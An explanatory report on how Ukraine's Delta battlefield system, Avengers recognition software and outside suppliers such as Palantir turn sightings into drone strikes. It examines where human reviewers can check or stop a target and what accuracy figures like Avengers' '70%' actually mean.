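# Software-driven targeting in the Russia–Ukraine war and the people who check the targets

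## The steps from sighting to strike and where a person can stop them

Ukraine's armed forces find and strike most of their targets with drones, which they coordinate with software. Their central battlefield management system, Delta, combines a shared digital map with tools for video, messaging, target assignment and drone missions. Soldiers use it to pool drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, to mark Russian positions, and to pass each target to a unit that can hit it. Foreign companies, including the American firm Palantir, supply further analysis. People still approve strikes, but it is unclear how much of a check their approval provides when the steps around it take minutes or less.

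### A front watched from the air

Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022 with long columns of armoured vehicles, a tactic few commanders on either side would try now. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), citing the French Institute of International Relations, reports that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, also gives a figure of about 80%, and adds that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. The 86% figure matters more for checking targets, because it means that whoever reviews a strike is mostly reviewing drone video. The most common attack drone is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its onboard camera, usually to crash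 it into the target.

Soldiers call the resulting strip of land the kill zone. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles wide on either side of a front more than 700 miles long, where putting one's head out of a foxhole can draw an attack. The commander of one Ukrainian corps expects the zone in the east to reach 30 kilometres on each side by the end of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*. Few infantry hold the line. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's Kill Zone* describes teams of two or three who hide in dugouts, often as lookouts, and call in drone strikes.

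The danger varies across that band. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that most FPV kills happen within about 3 kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions and that howitzers and mortars remain fundamental. He also observed that drone operators can see far more targets than they can hit.

Strikes need to be fast because targets move. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, trace Delta to volunteers who were flying reconnaissance drones in 2014. Word of a target reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time a gun could fire, so the volunteers created a shared map.

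### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. Western doctrine divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (*Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army forum The Cove). A slightly finer division makes it easier to see who can intervene and what information they would have.

1. Detection. A drone operator, a lookout or a program scanning video notices something. The operator can ignore it, and so can the duty officer, who watches the video feeds in a command post, logs targets and directs drone crews. Both have live pictures, but the officer has a lot of them: one near Pokrovsk, in Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), was following 16 to 18 broadcasts.

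2. Identification. Somebody decides what the thing is. In one command post Méheut and Konovalova saw software draw green frames around Russian equipment, blue around Ukrainian forces, and orange where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. A duty officer who doubts a frame can look at the video underneath it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025), reported from the command post of a drone regiment called Nemesis, has a scout recognising a tank in a white rectangle on a night-vision feed. A neighbouring unit's feed showed the gun still hot from firing, which was better confirmation than a longer stare at the rectangle.

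3. Entry on the map. The duty officer logs the coordinates, and Delta places a diamond-shaped marker that all units in the vicinity can see. The marker can then serve as a target nomination: a proposal, by a person or by software, to strike a particular object or person. The officer can hold the entry back. Colleagues elsewhere see a symbol, unless they open the video or the target's history.

4. Choice of weapon. Planners match the target to a crew and a munition. Kyiv Post, in a December 2024 report, describes a command post that sets the order of the crews and picks ammunition by the nature of the target. A planner can drop the target at this point, working from the map, the weather and a list of available drones. When the Nemesis chief of staff claimed the tank, no drone carried the right load, and the field crew needed seven or eight minutes to rearm one.

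5. Approval. A duty officer or commander orders the strike or refuses it. In the arrangement that The Cove recommends, a reconnaissance operator reports the target, the officer authorises the attack, and a separate pilot carries it out. The officer may have live video, a marker, or both.

6. Flight. The pilot can turn back and the command post can call the drone off. The pilot has the drone's camera; the command post may have a second drone's view as well. For some longer-range attacks the decisive moment comes earlier. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes a soldier programming each drone with its target on a laptop at the launch site. If nobody watches such a drone's camera on the way, the laptop is the last place where a person can catch a mistake.

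7. Final attack. An FPV pilot steers onto the target and can pull away while the video link holds. Some drones have lock-on, the moment when the drone's own software takes over following a chosen target. The pilot confirms the target and activates the function, and the drone needs no further input. With a working link the pilot can still nudge its path. Without one, the pilot has no way to stop it.

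8. Assessment. Another drone usually films the result. The pilots in UNITED24 Media's *A Day With Ukrainian Drone Unit Hunting Russian Troops in Pokrovsk* ask another operator on a shared chat whether they have hit. It is too late to stop this strike, but the person watching can stop the next one. In the attack that Méheut and Konovalova witnessed, on a Russian soldier running along a tree line, the first drone missed, and the duty officer sent the location and the video to two other units so that they could try.

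In practice, crews merge these steps. A pilot who hunts alone may go from detection to impact in seconds, with no second person involved. Crews have also shrunk. The pilot in hromadske's *Russians are just lying there, no one picks them up*, who drops explosives from small quadcopters, used to fly with a navigator who handled the coordinates and now does that work himself.

Crews sometimes call flights off. The Nemesis crew abandoned its pursuit of the tank when the tank sped away and the drone's battery fell below 20%. Later that night the regiment targeted a mansion that Russian troops were using as a command post. Its soldiers had watched the mansion for a long time, but on the first flight the planner could not find it on the night feed, and the drone went back for new batteries. Both episodes show that people can interrupt the chain late, but nobody decided that the target was wrong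 in either case. An aborted flight is weak evidence that someone checked the target unless the reason for it is known.

### Three uses of software

"AI targeting" is a loose label, and news reports attach it to programs that do quite different jobs.

Avengers, a platform inside Delta, detects Russian equipment in video streams from the front. Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. People can't study nearly that many closely. The software also helps rank the streams, so that a feed of empty fields gets less attention than one showing fighting, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The main error to worry about here is a false positive, where the software marks something that isn't a target as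 one. A person who looks at the video can catch this error before any drone takes off.

Sharing and assigning targets is separate from recognising them, and Delta's map can be used for the first without software that does the second. Operators watch drone feeds in Vezha, Delta's video tool, and place markers on the map, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). A mistaken marker reaches other units as fast as a correct one. In the same article, the head of a Ukrainian technology charity credits tools like Delta with dramatically reducing friendly fire, but she gives no figures. Her claim is plausible because the map shows where Ukrainian units are, but that information alone would not protect civilians.

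Software on the drone itself can steer it to the target. Some of these modules only follow a target the pilot has selected. Others add automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies objects such as vehicles or soldiers in images. The same kind of recognition can run in a command post or on a chip in the drone, which probably explains much of the confusion between the two. An error on the drone comes late and leaves little time to catch it. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit near Kharkiv, told CEPA that trees confuse the algorithms and that the software sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators double-check what it has locked onto. A weapons officer in a drone regiment told Watling that if his pilots could keep the video feed, they would use such a lock only against specific classes of target.

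A strike may involve all of these programs or only the map, so an investigator who knows only that "AI" played a part still knows very little about who could have stopped the strike.

### When approval is real

Officials and companies usually answer worries about these systems by saying there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a strike does not go ahead until a person approves its target. CSIS reports that in Ukraine, people still make the decisions to attack, but also that a drone proceeds without a human in the loop after lock-on. These statements are consistent because a person first approves the target, and the drone then completes an attack that the person may be unable to call off.

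The phrase applies both to an officer who checks each target carefully and to one who approves targets without checking. A review is nominal if the person approving the target lacks the time, information or authority to reject it when it is wrong.

A reviewer's time to check a target includes any time spent watching before the request arrived, so the interval between request and approval can overstate or understate it.

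To check a nomination, a reviewer needs independent information, meaning information that would probably have looked different if the nomination were wrong. Examples are a second drone's view, an intercepted call, or the record of earlier sightings. An officer who sees only the frame the software drew is looking at the nomination again, without independent information. Delta can supply better material. Méheut and Konovalova saw a tab for one Russian howitzer that listed when it was first sighted, how many times it had been attacked, and which units had attacked it.

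To stop a strike, a reviewer needs both the authority and the willingness to refuse it. An article in The Cove distinguishes training (the skill to fly), qualification (certified competence) and authority (a commander's delegated permission to decide on a target). A pilot may have the first two without the third. The article compares three ways of assigning that authority. An observer in a fire support team can authorise each attack. A commander can give the pilot one location and target description before launch and require fresh permission for any other target. The pilot can also decide alone, but the article rejects this option outright.

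It describes the split between an authorising officer and a separate pilot as the exception in Ukraine but gives no count, and most of the command posts that admit reporters do divide the work this way. A reader replying beneath it objected that making pilots depend on reconnaissance crews does not work, and that the feed into Delta already lets commanders intervene. The feed does allow this, provided that someone is watching it and is prepared to interrupt.

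Willingness to stop a strike is the hardest part to observe. The Cove recommends that commanders treat an aborted attack as correct conduct, not as a failure of initiative. Visitors to the Nemesis command post described a mood of hunter's excitement. The chief of staff was almost shouting for a drone while a rival unit went after the same tank. He may well have listened to an objection, but raising one would still have taken some courage.

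By these tests, an approval given in ten seconds can be substantive. In an invented example, a duty officer takes ten seconds to approve a request to strike a truck behind Russian lines. She has already watched the truck for an hour. She saw soldiers load shells into it, followed it along a track without losing sight of it, and saw no civilians near it. She needs the ten seconds only to check that it is still the same truck and still alone. If a civilian car had pulled up beside it, she would have refused, and her commander would have backed her.

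In another command post, an officer who has just come on shift sees a diamond labelled "truck" on the map and also approves in ten seconds, without opening any video. If the truck belonged to a farmer, he could not have known it from what was on his screen. His approval is nominal, but a log that recorded only response times would not distinguish it from the earlier one.

Small changes to the story would reverse these judgments. Ten seconds of clear video might have helped the second officer a good deal, while ten minutes with only the diamond to look at would have helped very little. The first officer's hour would lose most of its value if the truck was hidden under trees for part of it and a different truck drove out. The hour would have no value as a check if she had orders to approve every marked vehicle.

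For the same reason, a faster kill chain does not by itself mean worse review. Much of the time Delta saves was spent on radio calls, and a call that only repeats coordinates does not check the target. If a target will stay in view for five minutes and relaying its position takes four, cutting the relay to thirty seconds frees three and a half minutes, which a unit can use to look more carefully or to strike sooner. But a slow relay passes through more people, any of whom might question the target, and The Cove defends such delays as deliberately engineered friction. Faster handling also lets a unit take on more targets, so it may spend the minutes saved on one target on the next.

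Evidence on whether Ukrainian units use the time saved to check targets is scattered. Official documentation of Delta can show which checks the software allows, but not whether a tired officer uses them. Company claims, and investigations of those claims, bear on what outside analysis adds to a target nomination. Reporters can see who approves a strike and how quickly, but only in units that let them into their command posts. Developers' accounts and drone wreckage provide evidence of what happens after lock-on, and strike records provide evidence on the assessment step. Investigations of harm to civilians and misidentified soldiers start from errors that the checks did not stop. Legal rules and experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking) bear on how much review is enough.

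## How Delta turns sightings into assigned targets

Delta started as a shared map. Its developers have since added tools for video, automatic recognition, target assignment and flight planning, and each tool divides the work differently between the software and its user. Official descriptions cover that division fairly well but give much less detail on who may approve what.

### From volunteer project to ministerial order

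The volunteers who created Delta began flying commercial drones over eastern Ukraine in 2014, as a group called Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"). Legalov and Baryshnikov, in *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* ("Drones, Delta and others"), describe it as a kind of garage start-up, with an investment banker among its founders. The group lost all its drones to Russian electronic warfare during the fighting for Donetsk airport. Some of its members then joined the armed forces and developed drones and software there, including Delta. That work began in 2016, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which compares Delta with the Pentagon's long-delayed plan to link its sensors and weapons in one network.

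Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told Méheut and Konovalova that NATO financed Delta's development in the hope of moving Ukraine towards the alliance's doctrine of rapid coordination. The Ukrainian army held on to paper maps and radios for years. In 2020 the military disbanded the Aerorozvidka unit amid a scandal, but the group continued as a non-governmental organisation.

When Russian columns advanced on Kyiv in 2022, Honchar worked from a headquarters inside the nearly encircled city. He used Delta to combine intelligence reports with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses, and within days Ukrainian troops were striking the weaker points of the advance. This is a founder's account of his own product and may flatter it. A map can show a resident's tip beside drone footage, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

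Accounts of Delta's adoption give different years because the government adopted it in stages. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023, the year Legalov and Baryshnikov give for its formal adoption. CSIS reports that by August 2024 adoption covered the whole defence sector, including the National Guard, the border guards and the police. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed an order extending Delta to all levels of command as the "unified source for data exchange".

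Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*, found it unclear when Delta's integration would be complete, although the title of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* suggests that it already was. Two months later the ministry reported that the number of units using Delta had risen by nearly 10%, so some units had evidently been working without it. Delta's records of older strikes therefore probably have gaps where a unit used something else. By June 2026 Delta had more than 200,000 users, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026).

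### Sources and drone video

Delta takes in material from fixed cameras, other sensors and reconnaissance troops, as well as drone video, satellite images and intercepts. Staff combine this material at what the ministry calls situational awareness centres, in eight cities near the front. The servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and front-line units connect to them mostly through Starlink satellite terminals.

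Drone video reaches the command post through Vezha ("tower"), a program that a territorial defence battalion wrote and the ministry brought into Delta in 2024. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* gives the most detailed public account of how people use it. Its author, James Andreasen, is an American Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US command that supports Ukraine. He describes an operator with thirty live feeds on a dashboard. The video streams automatically, but the operator chooses which feeds to watch from a larger pool, by unit and area. Andreasen favours Delta and wants the US Army to license it, but he explains clicks and permissions that ministry press releases omit.

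In Delta Tube, a related streaming tool that CSIS describes, the owner of a stream controls who can see it. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it could mean that an officer in a neighbouring unit sees a marker on the map and can't open the live feed behind it. The record on the map can still include its own picture or clip. Vezha also has a voice channel, so people in different places can discuss the same footage while they study it.

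### Automatic recognition

Avengers, the ministry's recognition platform, scans connected video in the background, mainly for vehicles and military equipment. In Andreasen's account, an alert flashes beside a feed when the software detects a probable vehicle. The operator reviews the alert, chooses a class for the object and publishes it to a layer of the map. The choices include "car", "howitzer", "personnel", friendly, enemy and unknown, and operators are supposed to claim no more than the evidence supports.

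That click is the first real check on a machine's nomination. The "unknown" option improves the check, because an operator who had to choose between "enemy" and nothing would probably guess more often. In this workflow, Avengers doesn't put anything on the shared map by itself. The running soldier in Méheut and Konovalova's report also appeared on the map only after a duty officer logged his position.

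Developers can train recognition models on labelled material from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry's 2026 statement, *Smart weapons*, puts the collection at 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from Delta, showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aircraft such as Shahed drones. The list doesn't mention tractors, vans or ambulances. They may well be in the dataset as counterexamples, and it matters whether they are, because a model learns to distinguish a farmer's truck from a target partly by training on many images of farmers' trucks.

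Official claims about how Avengers performs in difficult conditions don't fit together very well. The ministry wrote in Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem* that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light. CSIS adds that it can tell decoys from real targets. But in October 2025 the ministry was still working on detection at night. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since low light and night aren't the same, but neither the ministry's claim about camouflaged vehicles nor CSIS's claim about decoys comes with an error rate.

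### What "70%" could mean

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, from October 2025, gives the two best-known figures for Avengers: an "accuracy rate of approximately 70% in identifying unique pieces of equipment" and an average of 2.2 seconds to detect an object. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* accordingly reported 70% accuracy. Kohanets' *AI-Powered Battle Network*, which drew on the same announcement, made a different claim, that the software identifies 70% of unique enemy equipment.

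Suppose that 100 Russian vehicles appear in the video in one day. If 70% is the share of equipment found, the software marks 70 of them and misses 30. It may also wrongly mark any number of other things. If 70% is the share of marks that are correct, 30 in every 100 marks are wrong, and the number of missed vehicles is unknown. Each invented case below fits one of these two readings.

| Russian vehicles found, of 100 | Wrong marks | Share of vehicles found | Share of marks that are right |
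|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 70% | 91% |
| 70 | 210 | 70% | 25% |
| 7 | 3 | 7% | 70% |
| 98 | 42 | 98% | 70% |

In the row with 210 wrong marks, three out of four alerts are false, and the operator learns to distrust or ignore them. In the row with 7, only one alert in eleven is false, but an operator who has just confirmed ten good alerts may not check the eleventh carefully.

Neither reading gives the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless objects the software sees that it wrongly marks. Calculating it would require knowing how many harmless objects passed in front of the cameras. Suppose all 42 wrong marks in the last row were civilian vehicles. The software wrongly marked one in ten civilian vehicles if 420 appeared in the video that day, but only one in a thousand if 42,000 did.

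The ministry's other statements favour the first reading. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, written earlier for a conference in London, states that the platform "can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams". According to the 2026 statement, it detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha. The October text adds indirect evidence, since it credits recent updates with significantly reducing false detections and repeated alerts on stationary objects. If 70% were the share of marks that are right, fewer false detections should have raised it, but the figure has stayed at 70% throughout. The share of vehicles found could easily have stayed the same. However, the press office may have reused an old number.

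The word "unique" also makes the 70% success rate harder to interpret. A tank that appears in three drones' feeds is one unique piece of equipment, and the software might count it as found after detecting it in only one of them. The success rate could then be 70% per tank but much lower per feed. "Identifying" might also mean naming the type correctly, in which case some of the errors would be tanks labelled as armoured carriers, which would still be military targets.

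The 2.2 seconds is the time the machine takes to detect an object, presumably counted from when the object comes into view, although the ministry doesn't define the starting point. It doesn't include the time a person spends looking at the alert or the remaining time before a strike.

The independent assessment that the ministry often mentions does not fill the gap either. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling* describes a review that checked Delta, Vezha and Avengers against more than 160 information security requirements and found no deviations. That result is reassuring about protection against hacking, but a recognition model can meet all of those requirements and still mark a combine harvester as a howitzer.

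### The map

Once a person publishes an object, it appears on Delta Monitor, the map at the centre of the system. Each object's record can hold coordinates, a time, an image or video, a classification, earlier observations, the current status and the handle of the user who reported it. Delta fills in some of these fields automatically. Other soldiers add sightings as they make them, and intelligence teams correct entries and distribute cleaned-up map layers to the force. Users can also set automatic alerts for a zone or a type of object.

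A reviewing officer can find a good deal of independent information in Delta. The officer can open the picture, check how old the sighting is, and write to the person who made it. Andreasen gives the example of a strike crew asking the crew that saw a vehicle whether it is still moving, and getting an answer.

Troops add more than 8 million new objects a month to Delta, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, or about three every second. Not all of them are targets, since the map also shows things like trenches and anti-tank barriers, but there are still too many for a central staff to examine each one as it arrives. Most checking therefore has to happen when a person publishes the object and when a person orders the strike.

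Entries can also be out of date. CSIS reports that Delta never deletes data, which helps analysts trace how a position developed but also means that a farmhouse may stay marked after the soldiers there have left. The next user may not notice if nobody has updated the status or if they don't read the date. Andreasen is enthusiastic about nearly everything else, but he wants American units to train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys, presumably because he expects them to meet these problems in real use.

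Access to the map is wide but restricted. Users log in with a security key or a second factor on a phone, and administrators can cut off an account or wipe a lost device. Each level of command has its own permissions. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, told Legalov and Baryshnikov that even junior commanders can use Delta, with some restrictions, while the US Army gives such information to a narrower group for fear of leaks. Wide access means more people can spot a mistake, but also that more drone operators could act on it.

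The publicly known permissions mostly concern seeing and sharing information. Public descriptions mention roles and tiers but do not specify which role may mark an object as hostile, change another unit's classification or close a target. Some secrecy is reasonable in wartime, since a list of privileges would help anyone trying to break into the system.

### Assignment and flight planning

In Delta's Target Hub module, users can create targets or add them from the map, rank them by priority, share them and assign them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. The module shows which targets another unit is already handling. Three combat formations, including the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, advised on its design.

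A grouping of the 8th Corps was the first formation to test it in combat, over two months near Ukraine's north-eastern border. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* reports that a scout or drone operator enters a target, Delta shows which friendly units are available to hit it, and someone sends the order. The corps compares this with a taxi service that assigns the nearest free car, although here a person picks the unit and gives the command.

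Target Hub also removed some of the chances to reject a target. Previously a unit sent a target report up the chain of command, where each superior could refuse it, and waited for a decision, sometimes for as long as three days by the corps' own account. It is hard to know how much scrutiny was lost. Euromaidan Press treats the old delay as a Soviet inheritance, in a force where junior officers fear punishment for crossing a superior, and reports may have spent much of that time sitting on desks. The corps mentions only the time it saved, and doesn't report how often superiors used to reject targets or why.

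The ministry expects the module to reduce the risk of errors, and the specific benefit it names is less duplication, such as two brigades using drones on the same truck. A truck wrongly identified as Russian would pass through the module like any other target. The announcement covers creating, assigning, sharing and prioritising targets, but mentions no step at which a second person must confirm a target before a crew can take it. Unit orders could require such a step, but Delta wouldn't enforce it, and practice could vary between units.

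Authority to strike comes from commanders. Andreasen writes that they still set the priorities, boundaries and restrictions, but that in Ukrainian practice they delegate much of the authority to engage to the lowest level able to act. In his example, the local commander has delegated it before the vehicle appears. Whoever holds that authority at the time decides whether to strike the vehicle, and the quality of their check depends on the quality of the picture they open. Higher headquarters can see the situation and redirect the effort, but those with delegated authority can strike without waiting for them.

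Mission Control coordinates drone flights. CSIS compares its appearance to an Excel spreadsheet, in which drone operators enter a time, a target location and a type of mission, such as reconnaissance, strike or correcting artillery fire. Its original purpose was to keep Ukrainian crews from jamming one another and crowding the same airspace. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* describes a version in which the unit commander plans the work and sends tasks to the crews, while neighbouring units and higher headquarters agree on areas of responsibility and routes.

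CSIS described this module when the war was nearly three years old and crews were already planning about 106,000 missions a month with it, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence dates its arrival to early 2026. The later date seems to mark when it became the single system for managing drones and replaced two paper report forms. Since then, crews have recorded their results directly in it, and it automatically produces dashboards for every headquarters from company to General Staff. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* that the same data is used for the points that units earn for verified kills.

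According to published descriptions, Mission Control records who flew where, with what drone and for what purpose, along with the launch point and route. The descriptions do not mention the name of the person who confirmed the target or the evidence that person relied on. An investigator could use such a record to establish which crew hit a house, but would have to ask the crew why they hit it.

### Programs beside and on top of Delta

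Ukrainian forces also do a lot of targeting in other Ukrainian software. Kropyva, a map program that first became popular with artillery units, was among the three most used combat systems in a ministry survey cited by CSIS. It shares data with Delta, but the two are not fully integrated, so some of a target's history may be lost when its record moves between them. GIS Arta, which also comes from the artillery, distributes fire missions among guns.

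Other programs supply information at an earlier stage. Zvook uses microphones and machine learning to pick out the sound of drones and missiles, and Griselda sorts incoming reports into structured data. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) found that military AI was experimental and overwhelmingly served supporting functions, as these programs do. The use of military AI has grown a lot since then. In 2026 the ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that units use to strike targets, most of which have nothing to do with Delta's map.

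The newest addition is SPECTR, a planning chatbot that connects to Delta and other software and answers commanders' questions. Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's AI centre, showed it to Méheut and Konovalova in August 2026. By late September several combat units were testing it, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. It processes battlefield data, looks for patterns, makes recommendations for planning operations and handles some of the paperwork at headquarters. Tsvok wants it to help commanders choose the most effective course of action and anticipate Russian moves.

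SPECTR is easy to confuse with Delta's AI assistant. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* describes a help-desk chatbot that explains, for instance, how to draw a route in Delta. The chatbot answers from designated help material and has no evident role in choosing targets. A separate planning model, Marichka, estimates losses and compares courses of action for brigade staffs. As of July 2026, its developers had tried it only on test data, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*.

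### Whether Delta picks the targets

In the official descriptions, Delta mostly distributes targets, though newspaper accounts can give the impression that it decides what to hit. Méheut and Konovalova write that the system distributes targets to thousands of drones, and they mention a case in which it "stitched the data together" and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. It is unclear whether software made that connection or an analyst noticed it once scattered sightings were on one map, and the two would call for quite different checks.

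A rough calculation also suggests that people were the main source of targets, at least in 2024. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reports that Avengers detects 12,000 targets a week, or about 52,000 a month. CSIS found that military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to the map at around the same time. Even if operators had accepted every detection, the software would have supplied fewer than one in ten entries. The share may be much higher now, but the ministry's newer figure of 8 million objects can't be used to update the estimate because it covers more than enemy positions.

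Three functions come close to recommending targets. Avengers suggests objects in video, and an operator decides whether they go on the map. Target Hub suggests units that could carry out a strike, but not which target to strike. Alerts draw a user's attention to zones and object types that the user chose beforehand. In the documented workflow, people rank the targets. Users set priorities in Target Hub, and commanders can change them. The official descriptions of Target Hub and Delta Monitor don't mention any software-computed score for how valuable or certain a target is.

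SPECTR could change this. A recommendation to attack along a certain road is not yet a target nomination, but a commander who accepts it also accepts a view of which guns and depots along that road matter. If SPECTR then ranks them, Delta's users will be approving a machine's priorities, which are harder to check than a frame around a vehicle. An operator can see from the video that the vehicle is a tractor, but a commander would have to redo much of the analysis to see that the third item on a list should have been the ninth.

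### What the documents leave out

The ministry's 2026 statement on AI weapons gives a human operator the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Nothing in Delta's documented design contradicts this. An operator can reject an alert, label an object "unknown", open the evidence or write to the source.

A description of the interface can't establish how often operators do any of this. An officer may publish an alert after checking it carefully, or may rush it because forty more are waiting. One unit may require two people to agree on every target while another lets a single pilot mark and strike alone, and both would use the same screens. Press releases are also less reliable as evidence because the ministry is trying to interest allied armies in the system and has little reason to publicize where its soldiers find it confusing.

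Delta probably already holds much of the missing information. Its records include times and user handles, and entries are never deleted. The ministry could use them to work out what share of Avengers alerts operators dismiss, how long they spend on each one, and whether both numbers fall towards the end of a night shift. If a unit had dismissed none of its last thousand alerts, either the software was remarkably accurate or the operator had stopped checking.

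## Palantir and other outside suppliers of targeting analysis

Ukrainian units get some of their targets from abroad. Satellite companies sell images, allied governments share intercepts, and American officers in Germany have passed Ukraine the locations of Russian forces. Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, is the best known of these suppliers, partly because its chief executive, Alex Karp, once said it was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting. Much of what the public knows about Palantir's role comes from the company or from officials who work with it, and reporters have confirmed only some of what they say.

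### From Karp's visit to the Dataroom

Karp walked across the Polish border on 1 June 2022 and met President Volodymyr Zelensky in a bunker in Kyiv the next day. *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, a TIME cover story (Bergengruen, 2024), reports that Karp offered to open an office and deploy Palantir's software for Ukraine's defence. Palantir didn't charge Ukraine for the software, although the company's earnings data suggested that partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset the cost.

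By early 2024 more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's products, often for work unrelated to strikes. Officials showed Bergengruen the software for keeping schools open during air raids and deciding which land to clear of mines first. A ministry's partnership with Palantir is therefore weak evidence that the company helps choose targets.

Karp returned to Kyiv on 12 May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, published a list of Ukraine's joint work with Palantir, which Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) reproduces. It includes analysing Russian air attacks, using AI to process large volumes of intelligence, and planning strikes deep inside Russia.

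Fedorov also described the Brave1 Dataroom, a platform Ukraine had launched with Palantir that January, where developers train AI models with Ukrainian combat data. By his count, more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models that detect and intercept aerial targets. Accounts differ on who has access. UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview with Karp in a government-backed outlet, presents the Dataroom as a secure space for Ukrainian companies. Hunder, in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, describes it as a way to share data with allied countries. The accounts may differ simply because Ukraine widened access. Legalov and Baryshnikov describe the broader arrangement as help for Ukraine in exchange for data from real drone flights.

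Officials aim to identify 100% of aerial targets and intercept at least 95% of them. The models Fedorov described search the sky for Shahed drones, which is easier than identifying targets on the ground because they never have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A model could also learn to make that distinction from combat video, but if the people who labelled the footage had mistaken a farmer for a soldier, the model would learn their mistake.

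### From a data feed to a proposed target

A Palantir engineer in Kyiv showed Bergengruen how the software combines drone video, satellite images and reports from people on the ground. It also uses radar images, which can be taken through cloud, and thermal images, which can reveal troop movements and artillery fire. Palantir trained Ukrainian officials to use a tool called MetaConstellation, which uses commercial satellites and other commercial data to give a nearly live picture of an area. The software adds classified material from Ukraine and its allies. AI models can then present officers with options for attacking enemy positions.

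In an invented example, a radar satellite detects a dozen truck-sized shapes beside a wood, 60 kilometres behind the front. An analyst checks the other material for the same spot and finds a thermal image with warm engines, an intercepted call that mentions fuel, and a week-old photograph showing the clearing empty. She proposes a fuel depot as a target, with coordinates and a time. The software lists the launchers within range, and a commander decides whether to use one.

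The analyst has much more evidence than a duty officer looking at a diamond on a map, but her sources may not be as independent as they look. She may have requested the thermal image because of the call, and read the warm shapes as fuel trucks because the call had mentioned fuel. A farm that sells diesel to Russian soldiers could produce the same evidence. A commander who opens each item might notice that nobody has seen a military vehicle, but one who sees only "fuel depot, three sources" would have no reason to doubt it.

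Radar makes this problem worse because it shows an object's shape better than its identity. According to an article from the think tank CIRSD, satellites from the American company Capella can resolve details smaller than 20 inches in any weather. At that resolution, a lorry is roughly 5 pixels wide and 15 long, which is enough to count lorries but probably not to tell whose they are.

The Insider's *General AI* (2026), citing Palantir's description of an "AI-powered kill chain", reports that Gotham, the company's platform for armies and intelligence agencies, also lets users direct sensors at a suspected target. A second look with these sensors is a check if the analyst would drop the target when the new image showed a farmyard. Palantir told Bergengruen that its models improve with each strike, but that requires someone to record correctly what each strike hit.

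### "Most of the targeting"

On 1 February 2023, Karp made his best-known claim, that Palantir is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", in remarks reported by Reuters (Dastin, 2023). A company spokesperson said the software helps Ukraine hit targets such as tanks and artillery.

Karp's sentence gives no number of strikes and does not define targeting. The term could cover software that detects a gun, stores a satellite image that someone consults, or suggests which weapon to use. Under a broad definition, Palantir would get credit for a strike even if an analyst had only opened one satellite image in its software and a drone crew later found and destroyed the gun on its own.

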